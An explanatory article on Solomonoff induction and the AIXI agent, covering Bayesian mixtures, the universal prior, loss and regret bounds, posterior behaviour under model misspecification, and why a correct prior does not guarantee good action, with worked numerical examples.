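# Can efficient algorithms approximate Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

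## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It starts with a prior that gives some weight to every process a computer could carry out, with more weight on processes that have short programs, and updates those weights by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive. AIXI is an agent that uses the same kind of prior to predict the results of its actions, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Both describe ideal learning with unlimited computation. No computer can run either of them exactly, so their practical use depends on how well a more efficient algorithm can approximate them.

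*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes Solomonoff induction as the Bayesian framework combined with algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

### Bayesian mixtures

Suppose symbols arrive one at a time, each either 0 or 1. The symbols so far form the history, x. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next symbol, given the history so far. Multiplying the probabilities that ν gives to the successive symbols in x yields ν(x), the probability of the whole history under ν. The predictor does not know the true environment, μ.

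What the predictor does have is a list of candidate environments, finite or countably infinite, and a prior weight w(ν) for each. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ averages the candidates by weight:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

After the history x, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of each candidate into its posterior weight:

$$w(\nu\mid x)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

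The predictor then assigns probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x) to the next symbol being a, where xa is the history x followed by a. This equals the posterior-weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

In a small example, the candidates are "always 1" with prior weight 1/2, "alternating 1, 0, 1, 0, …" with weight 1/4, and "fair coin" with weight 1/4. The data are 1, 0, 1. "Always 1" gives this history probability 0, alternation gives it probability 1, and the coin gives it 1/8. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0, 1/4 and 1/32, which add up to ξ(101) = 9/32. Dividing by that total gives posterior weights of 8/9 for alternation and 1/9 for the coin. Alternation gives probability 1 to a 0 coming next and the coin gives it 1/2, so the mixture gives it 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18.

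| Observed so far | Always 1 | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

The single 0 permanently rules out "always 1", since no later data can raise a posterior weight of zero. The coin hypothesis is consistent with any sequence, but each further symbol that fits the alternating pattern halves the coin's weight relative to alternation.

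The mixture also has a property called dominance. For every candidate ν and every history x,

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

The inequality holds because its right-hand side is one term of the sum that defines ξ, and the other terms are not negative. In the example, ξ(101) = 9/32 is at least 1/4 × 1. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call this inequality the key to the strong convergence results for Solomonoff induction, because it limits how far the mixture's probability can fall below the true distribution's whenever the true distribution is among the candidates.

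### The universal prior

The three hypotheses above were enough because one of them happened to fit the data. Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and giving each a weight based on the length of its program.

This needs a fixed notion of a program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. The theory uses monotone machines, which read their input tape and write their output from left to right, without ever going back on either. Once the output begins with x, later computation therefore cannot change that.

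The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U produce x. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. K applies to environments too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists all the environments in a fixed order and defines an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number in the list.

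K depends on the choice of U, but only up to an additive constant. Let V be another universal machine. Some fixed string, c bits long, makes V simulate U. Adding that string to the front of any program for U gives a program for V with the same output, so any object's complexity on V exceeds its complexity on U by at most c bits. The same argument works in the other direction. But the constant can be large. A 1,000-bit constant hardly matters for an object whose shortest program is a million bits long, but it can dominate for an object whose shortest program is 20 bits long. In a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, a 1,000-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of 2^1000.

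Now fill the input tape of U with fair coin flips and let it run. The universal prior gives a history x the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes this as

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of p, and x* means any output that starts with x. The sum runs over minimal programs: those that U has read to the end, and no further, at the moment it writes the last symbol of x. Random flips reproduce a given program of length ℓ(p) with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so the events exclude each other and their probabilities add. If some 100-bit program prints 1 forever, it adds $2^{-100}$ to the probability of every all-ones history, however long. The fair coin's probability for the same history halves with each symbol, and falls below that after 100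 of them.

A sum over deterministic programs can cover random processes because, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, many of the programs are samplers: U reads the code of some machine T from the front of the tape, and T uses the remaining flips as its source of randomness. For example, a machine that copies its input to its output simulates a fair coin. A fraction $2^{-\ell(T)}$ of all tapes begins with the code for T, where ℓ(T) is the length of that code. M therefore dominates T's distribution with weight $2^{-\ell(T)}$, meaning that M(x) is at least $2^{-\ell(T)}$ times the probability that T produces x.

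For a large class of statistical models with continuous parameters, Troiani and Murfet construct a single machine that samples the parameters to increasing precision as it runs and generates data from them. The probability it assigns to every data set is within a factor of about 5 of the model's probability averaged over the parameters. The universal prior therefore does at least as well as a Bayesian statistician who started with that model, up to a constant that accounts for the model's description.

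The same prior has a second form, which looks more like the mixture in the example:

$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The two agree up to a constant factor, and most results hold for either.

Hutter cites two old maxims that give some justification for these weights. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, and Occam's razor prefers the simplest. Sunehag and Hutter instead derive the weights from indifference. They treat each next bit of a code as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an object with a code of length n receives $2^{-n}$. The weights therefore depend on the code chosen. In their example, a box holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one letter per object gives each of them 1/3. Using a universal machine limits the effect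 of this choice to a constant factor, but someone still has to choose the machine.

### Why it is only a semimeasure

An ordinary probability distribution, or measure, splits the probability of a history completely among its continuations, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to that of x. The universal prior satisfies only

$$M(x0)+M(x1)\;\le\;M(x)$$

and a function with this weaker property is a semimeasure. The missing probability belongs to programs that write x and then never write another symbol. A program might print 1, 0 and then loop forever. It contributes to M(10) but to neither M(100) nor M(101).

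Removing such programs from the sum would solve the problem, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs define true probability measures, so the mixture has to include the defective ones. It therefore includes all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below with increasing accuracy, even if no program can compute the remaining error. M is itself lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to its estimate of M(x) each time a program p prints x.

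The gap is a minor problem for prediction, and Hutter notes that rescaling can correct it. But an agent has to choose how to interpret the missing probability before it can put a value on its future. *Value Under Ignorance* describes two interpretations. The missing probability can be the chance that the sequence ends there, or it can be a defect of the predictor, which has failed to assign part of its belief to any continuation. Under the second interpretation, a family of probability distributions is compatible with the predictor's belief.

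### From predicting to acting

AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is now the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. An environment gives the probability of each next percept from the history and the latest action, and percepts never depend on future actions.

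AIXI uses nearly the same mixture as Solomonoff induction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the weighted sum of the probabilities that the candidate environments assign to the percepts, given the actions. Only percepts change the posterior, because the agent chose the actions itself.

The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of its rewards up to a last cycle m, the horizon. To find the highest possible value in an environment ν after a history h, one works with a recursion:

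$$V^*_{\nu}(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r+V^*_{\nu}(hae)\,\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward in e, hae is the history with one more action and percept, and the value after cycle m is zero. This calculation, called expectimax, alternates between maximizing over the agent's actions and averaging over the environment's percepts until it reaches the horizon. If ν is the true environment μ, no policy has a higher expected reward than the one expectimax finds.

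The agent does not know μ, and so AIXI puts the universal mixture in its place. Written out in full, its action in cycle k is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum, which does the learning, runs over every program q that outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and it weights each program by its length. The agent has already received the percepts up to cycle k − 1, so any program that gets them wrong is excluded. This is Bayes' rule without the division by ξ(x), which Hutter omits because it is the same for every action. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the horizon in one possible future. The terms to the left of the bracket do the planning. They average over the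 last percept, choose the best last action, average over the percept before that, and so on back to the present. "Arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation with a longer history.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) separates planning from learning. In a planning problem, the true environment is given and the difficulty is computing a good policy. In a learning problem, the agent has to learn what the environment is from observation. AIXI does both in one formula.

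Suppose an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0.6 or open one of two doors. One door always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each arrangement. With a horizon of one cycle, the agent takes the safe option, because opening a door has an expected reward of only 0.5. With two cycles, taking the safe option twice yields 1.2. Opening a door yields 0.5 on average and reveals which door gives 1, so the agent can get 1 in the next cycle, for an expected total of 1.5. The agent therefore opens a door. It does so without a curiosity bonus because it plans over future histories in which its posterior has already changed, and so values information by the rewards it makes possible, though whether AIXI explores enough is a harder question.

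The example also shows that the agent's behavior depends heavily on the horizon. Hutter illustrates this with chess, where an agent rewarded only at the end of a won game plays very badly if it looks just one reward ahead. He calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Many later treatments discount distant rewards instead, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, along with a computable environment and the universal prior.

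### Origins and purpose

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed several models of induction. One of them assigned prior probabilities to sequences based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. The paper was exploratory, and Solomonoff acknowledged that it contained few rigorous results. The theorem that the predictions converge to the true probabilities came in 1978. Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same notion of complexity. According to an obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff was first, but his work drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968, and by then the measure was becoming known by Kolmogorov's name.

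Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and published a book on it in 2005. He proposed it as a mathematical definition of what an artificial intelligence should do, not as a program to run. His 2003 account starts by observing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not tell anyone how to build a machine that drives a car or survives in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. Hutter also expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer cycles, but he labelled this a claim and not a theorem. Leike's thesis later argued that the optimality properties proved for AIXI up to then either depend on the choice of prior or hold for every policy.

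## What does a predictor gain when its prior contains the truth, and lose when it does not?

If the true environment μ is one of the candidates in a Bayesian mixture, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew μ from the start by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence runs. The assumption that μ is among the candidates is called realizability. Without it, only part of the guarantee holds. This matters for practical algorithms because a program with limited time can consider only a limited class of environments, which will often exclude the true one.

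### A fixed total of lost bits

Log loss measures how much probability a predictor gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if the predictor gave the symbol that occurred probability 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave it 1/8. The losses on the symbols of a history x add up to −log ξ(x), with logarithms to base 2.

The proof starts from dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives, for every history x,

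$$-\log \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log \mu(x)+\log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The next step averages over histories of length n drawn from μ. The expected difference between the two losses is the KL divergence of the mixture from the truth over n symbols:

$$D_n=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\right]\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Both μ(x) and ξ(x) are products with one factor per symbol, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per symbol. Taking expectations term by term splits the total into the errors of the separate predictions:

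$$D_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mu(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the history before symbol t. KL divergence is never negative and the right-hand side does not depend on n, so the sum stays finite even over an infinite sequence. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives this derivation for any finite alphabet.

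If μ has a prior weight of 2^−20, the mixture loses at most 20 bits over all time, on average over the sequences μ might produce. That is at most 0.02 bits per symbol over the first thousand symbols and 0.00002 over the first million. With the universal prior, the bound is about K(μ) bits, so the mixture loses at most about 1,000 bits in an environment with a 1,000-bit program.

The bound limits how many bits the predictor loses in total, but not when it loses them. For example, a short program can produce a million ones followed by zeros, so the universal prior gives that sequence a reasonable weight. But by the time the first zero arrives, the mixture will be almost certain that the next symbol is a 1, and it will lose many of its bits on that zero.

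### From bits to errors

Log loss is convenient for proofs, but a user may care more about how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a version for squared error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{a}\bigl(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

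The logarithm here is natural, so a weight of 2^−20 gives a limit of 13.9. With binary symbols, each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.02 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 693 over all time. Because the sum is finite, the difference between the predicted and true probabilities also goes to zero with probability 1.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, restate the result in terms of how much data the predictor needs. Suppose a randomized program of s bits generates the sequence. To bring its predictions within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions, Solomonoff induction needs a number of observations proportional to s/(ε²δ). This number grows only linearly with the program's length, even though the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit.

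When μ is deterministic and the predictor guesses the more probable symbol, each mistake at least halves ξ(x), because the correct symbol had a probability of at most 1/2. Dominance keeps ξ(x) at or above 2^−20, so the predictor can make at most 20 mistakes. Leike works through this case. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows that, in the same setting, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong symbols add up to at most ln 1/w(μ), which is 13.9 here.

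When the source is random, even a predictor that knows μ makes errors. Hutter bounds the expected number of extra errors the mixture makes by 2b + 2√(bE), where b is ln 1/w(μ) and E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors. If E is 10,000 and b is 13.9, the mixture makes at most about 772 more errors in expectation. These extra errors occur mostly where the true probabilities are close to 1/2, because a small misjudgment there can change the guess. Leike proves that if the true probability of a binary symbol always stays at least 0.1 away from 1/2, the expected excess is at most b/0.1, which is 139 errors over all time.

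Based on such results, Leike and Hutter (2015) say in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that Solomonoff induction "arguably solves the induction problem" for data from any computable source. But the proof requires w(μ) to be positive, because a weight of zero makes the bound infinite.

### Merging of opinions

The bounds so far concern the next symbol. A predictor may also have beliefs about the distant future, or about the sequence as a whole. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that these converge too, under a condition on the two distributions known as absolute continuity: every event to which ξ gives probability zero must also have probability zero under μ. If that holds, then with μ-probability 1

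$$\sup_{A}\,\bigl|\,\xi(A\mid x_{<t})-\mu(A\mid x_{<t})\,\bigr|\;\to\;0$$

where A ranges over all events, including events that depend on the entire infinite sequence. Dominance implies the condition, because ξ(A) is at least w(μ)μ(A) for every event A.

The theorem also helps with an old puzzle about induction, which is how anyone can become confident that all ravens are black after seeing finitely many black ravens. Leike, following Rathmanner and Hutter, treats each observation as one of four symbols: a black raven, a raven of another color, a black object that is not a raven, or an object that is neither. "All ravens are black" is the event that the second symbol never occurs. If the true source never produces that symbol and the mixture contains the source, the probability that the mixture assigns to this event converges to 1.

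QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents the theorem as a result about two agents with different priors who watch the same data. If each agent's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, each agent assigns probability 1 to their forecasts merging.

Absolute continuity requires more than a positive probability for every finite history. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and one that lands heads with probability 2/3 can both produce any finite record of tosses. But the event that the long-run frequency of heads is at most 1/2 has probability 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second, so neither distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

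A predictor can learn to forecast the next symbol well even when its prior gives the true distribution probability zero. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior over all biases. That prior gives any single bias probability zero, yet the rule's forecasts of the next toss converge to the true probability for every coin. However, Leike notes that no predictor can merge with every coin in the full Blackwell–Dubins sense. Covering a continuum of biases also means that the excess log loss, measured relative to the true distribution, is no longer bounded by a constant. For smooth models with d parameters, Hutter derives a bound that grows as (d/2) ln n. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a uniform prior, that bound is about 6.3 bits.

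*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem's meaning depends on what μ represents. The theorem holds with probability 1 under μ, so if μ is only someone's opinion, the theorem is about that person's beliefs rather than reality. To conclude that the predictions are accurate, one must also assume that the world's data are drawn from μ.

### The same bound with no true environment

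The first inequality in the proof held before any averaging took place, and μ's role there could have gone to any other candidate. For every candidate ν and every sequence x,

$$-\log \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log \nu(x)+\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The bound holds for any sequence x, whatever its source, so it limits the mixture's regret, which is its excess loss over the best forecaster it contains. For example, if a mixture gives equal weight to 1,000 forecasters, its total log loss is at most 10 bits more than the best forecaster's, even if an adversary wrote the sequence after studying all of them.

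By the same inequality, the predictions converge to the truth when the class contains it. Otherwise, the mixture still predicts nearly as well as any member of the class, but it does well in absolute terms only if some member does.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, adopt the regret interpretation of AIXI. They describe the hypotheses as experts and the posterior weights as the trust placed in each. Whenever an expert predicts better than the mixture, it gains trust, and the mixture would be copying that expert exactly before its losses relative to the expert exceeded the bound. On this view, the Solomonoff prior resembles an ideal machine learning algorithm that can learn to imitate any other algorithm. They conclude that AIXI assumes all possible algorithms are computable but need not assume the world is, and that its predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable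 predictor.

Researchers disagree about how much realizability matters in practice. Hutter considers it a very weak assumption for the universal class, arguing that all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. Demski and Garrabrant worry less about uncomputable physics than about the agent's size. AIXI satisfies the assumption by being much bigger than the environment it learns about, but an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Demski and Garrabrant's point seems more important for efficient approximation, because Hutter's argument applies to a class that no computer can search and gives no reason to expect a searchable class to contain the truth.

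Demski and Garrabrant note that when the truth is outside the class, the regret bound still holds but other things can go wrong. The posterior may oscillate forever. Probabilities may be uncalibrated, so events given a 70 percent chance do not occur 70 percent of the time. Estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be bad. Demski and Garrabrant add that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions need realizability, because a bound on prediction loss over the observed history does not cover the results of actions the agent never took.

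The regret interpretation also depends on log loss. For error counts on arbitrary sequences, researchers developed a separate family of algorithms called prediction with expert advice. These algorithms reweight the experts after each symbol, as Bayes' rule does, but a tunable parameter controls how strongly. Hutter quotes a bound for one of them. On every sequence, its total loss exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most 2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N), where L is the best expert's loss. With 1,000 experts and a best loss of 10,000, the maximum excess is about 1,070. Hutter's own error bound for the Bayesian mixture has a closely similar formula, but it holds only on average over data from a source in the class.

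### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A simple coin example produces several of the failures on Demski and Garrabrant's list. The coin is fair, but the predictor's prior allows only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/3 and that heads has probability 2/3, with weight 1/2 on each. Heads is twice as probable under the second hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favor of the second and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, the odds are 2^(heads − tails).

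The difference between heads and tails is a random walk. After 10,000 tosses its standard deviation is 100, so odds of around 2^100 to 1 are typical. In about 93 percent of runs, the posterior favors one of the two false hypotheses by more than 1,000 to 1. More data does not help, because the random walk returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1. The posterior will keep swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other, with longer and longer intervals between swings.

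While the posterior is close to certain of 2/3, the predictor gives heads a probability of about 67 percent and heads comes up half the time. Each toss then costs on average

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{2/3}+\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1/3}\approx 0.085$$

bits more than the correct prediction would. Over 10,000 tosses the expected total is about 810 bits. It falls a little short of 850 because the mixture predicts almost perfectly in the short periods when its weights are nearly equal.

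Yet the regret bound holds on every one of these sequences, keeping the mixture's loss within log 1/w = 1 bit of the better hypothesis's loss. The bound is not much use here, because the better hypothesis is about 0.085 bits per toss worse than the truth.

Such a predictor can also lose money. Suppose someone offers it tickets at 0.60 each that pay 1 if the next toss is heads. It assigns heads a probability of 2/3, so each ticket appears to be worth 0.067 more than its price. But the true probability is 1/2, so the expected loss is 0.10 per ticket, or 100 over a thousand tickets.

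Changing the coin's true bias, with the same two hypotheses, gives the following:

| True probability of heads | Expected heads minus tails after 10,000 tosses | Posterior in the long run | Extra log loss per toss in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3,333 | settles on 2/3, the truth | approaches 0 |
| 0.51 | 200 | settles on 2/3, which is false | 0.075 bits |
| 1/2 | 0 | never settles | 0.085 bits |

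A class that leaves out the truth does not always cause this much damage. Hutter identifies two harmless cases. In one, nature picks a member of the class at random at the start and then generates all the data from it. The resulting process need not be in the class, but the mixture still dominates it. (The fair coin is not such a process. Choosing once between the biases 1/3 and 2/3 gives a long-run frequency of 1/3 or 2/3, and never 1/2.) The other case is a near miss. For any candidate ν,

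$$D_n\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)$$

where the last term is the KL divergence of ν from μ over n symbols. If some candidate has a divergence that never exceeds 5 bits in total, the guarantee gets worse by 5 bits and is otherwise unchanged. For the two-hypothesis prior and the fair coin, the last term grows by 0.085 bits with every toss. An algorithm that computes the mixture only approximately can add a further error, even when the truth is in the class.

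### When the posterior settles on the wrong answer

Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model Is Incorrect* (1966) that, for independent observations from a fixed source and under some regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If one candidate is closest, its weight approaches 1, as in the 0.51 row of the table. If several tie, the posterior need not settle on any of them, as with the fair coin.

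Being closest in KL divergence means having the lowest expected log loss. Whether that is good enough depends on what the predictions are for. Leike gives an example where the true probability of heads is 1/3 and the predictor believes it is 1/4. Its beliefs never merge with the truth, but it makes no extra errors because it always guesses tails, which is the best guess under either probability.

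The harm can be permanent. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2007), Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed a classification problem in which the Bayesian classifier's error rate stays above that of the best classifier in its class, however much data it receives. A simplified version with concrete numbers shows how this happens.

Each example has a label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an endless list of binary features. Each feature is also a classifier, which guesses that the label equals the feature. Forty percent of the examples are easy, and on those every feature equals the label. On the other 60 percent, feature 0 equals the label two-thirds of the time, and all other features are independent coin flips. Feature 0 is therefore wrong on 20 percent of all examples, and every other feature is wrong on 30 percent. Each of the Bayesian's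 hypotheses gives its feature a single error rate for easy and hard examples alike, which is the model's only mistake.

Under that assumption, encoding the labels with feature 0 takes about 0.72 bits per example, the entropy of a 20 percent error rate. After n examples, about 0.6n have been hard, and any other given feature matches all of those by luck with probability 2^(−0.6n). Since the list of features is endless, one among roughly the first 2^(0.6n) will have matched them all. If the prior weights decline slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/j for feature j, that feature has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.6n). Specifying it takes about 0.6 bits per example, and encoding the labels with it takes almost none, because it fits them perfectly. Since 0.6 is less than 0.72, the posterior moves to the lucky features.

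On the next hard example, these features again predict no better than coin flips. Some predict wrongly and lose their weight, but others further down the list have matched every example so far and take their place. The Bayesian classifier's error rate therefore stays near 30 percent, even though the class contains a classifier with an error rate of 20 percent.

The mixture easily satisfies the log-loss guarantee here. On hard examples the lucky features disagree, so the mixture assigns probabilities near 1/2, and its average loss is about 0.6 bits, compared with 0.72 for the best single hypothesis. Combining many bad hypotheses gives the mixture a lower log loss than any single hypothesis, but it makes more classification errors than the best one.

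The wrong noise assumption causes the trouble. Suppose the class also contained the hypothesis that feature 0 is wrong a third of the time on hard examples and never on easy ones. Hard examples are easy to recognize because the features disagree on them. This hypothesis would have a log loss of about 0.55 bits per example, less than the lucky features' 0.6, so the posterior would move to it.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary linear regression, so it does not depend on an artificial problem with infinitely many features. They simulated data in which the noise varied from point to point, with no noise at many points, and fitted a standard model that assumes constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on worse and worse models with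 more and more parameters. The data contained no outliers, which are often blamed when a regression fails. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the problem to the same effect as in the classification example, which they call hypercompression: a mixture predicts much better than the distributions it averages.

### Repairs

Their proposed remedy is to make the posterior respond less strongly to the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

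$$w_\eta(\nu\mid x)\;\propto\;w(\nu)\,\nu(x)^{\eta}$$

Setting the exponent η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior. In the classification example, setting it to 1/2 halves the penalty for feature 0's errors, from 0.72 bits per example to 0.36. The penalty for a perfectly lucky feature stays at 0.6 bits because it comes from the prior, which the exponent does not change. Features that fit only partly by luck still have a penalty of at least 0.41 bits. Feature 0 therefore has the smallest penalty, so the posterior moves to it and the error rate falls to 20 percent.

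The exponent η has to be small enough, and the threshold, which is near 0.8 in this example, depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each of several values of η, it runs through the sample in order and measures how well hypotheses drawn from the tempered posterior predict the next point. It then keeps the value with the lowest total loss. The method did well on their simulated regressions, but it requires repeating the inference many times.

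Tempering also slows learning when nothing was wrong. If a predictor averages the candidates with tempered weights, its regret bound in log loss rises from log 1/w(ν) to

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

so a limit of 20 bits becomes 40 bits at η = 1/2 and 200 bits at η = 1/10. If log loss is the only thing that matters, ordinary Bayesian updating has the better guarantee.

Tempering also cannot supply a missing hypothesis, and a constant exponent only delays the false certainty. With η = 1/10, the odds in the fair-coin example are typically around 2^10 after 10,000 tosses, instead of around 2^100, but they reach around 2^100 after a million tosses.

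Enlarging the class works much better for the coin. A uniform prior over all biases reduces the expected loss over 10,000 tosses from about 810 bits to about 6. But choosing a larger class requires some idea of what the original left out, and using it takes more computation. The universal prior avoids the need to guess but cannot be computed exactly. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses hypotheses that describe only some aspects of the environment, so a hypothesis can be true without being complete.

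## Is a prior that contains the truth enough for good action?

A prior that contains the truth is enough for good prediction, but not for good action. The log 1/w bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions an agent takes, not those that other actions would have produced. An agent can therefore predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still miss other actions that would have led to much better results.

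### What the agent never tries

Suppose an agent has two actions. The familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The untried action is irreversible, and after it the reward is either always 1 or always 0, whatever the agent does next. The agent gives prior weight 0.1 to the environment where that reward is 1 and 0.9 to the environment where it is 0.

The untried action has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, so the agent takes the familiar one, which gives a reward of exactly 0.5 in both environments. Because the reward is the same in both, Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the favorable environment is the true one, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever. Its predictions are perfect throughout, so its total prediction loss is zero, while the bound allows 3.3 bits.

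Irreversibility matters here because a patient Bayesian agent would try the action if it could return to the familiar one after one disappointing step. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever has value 1. With the option to return, trying the action is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5γ, which is more than the familiar action's 0.5 if γ is above 8/9.

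Leike describes the general pattern as the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An agent learns on-policy when it learns the value of the policy it follows, and off-policy when it learns the value of other policies. If the prior contains the true environment μ, then for any policy π

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\to\;0$$

with probability 1, where $h_t$ is the history that π has produced by step t. This follows from the merging of opinions, because the value of a policy depends only on the future percepts it leads to. There is no such result for the policies the agent does not follow. If the agent overrates an alternative, it will try it and find out. If it underrates one, it may never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

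### Bayes-optimality and dogmatic priors

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this expected reward as a measure of intelligence in 2007. If the measure uses the same prior as AIXI, then AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined what happens when they use different ones. Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever, which they call "hell". They then define a new mixture:

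$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift weight between them. Deviating from π leads to hell with probability 1/(1+ε), so deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε), however good the world outside hell is. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent follows π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01.

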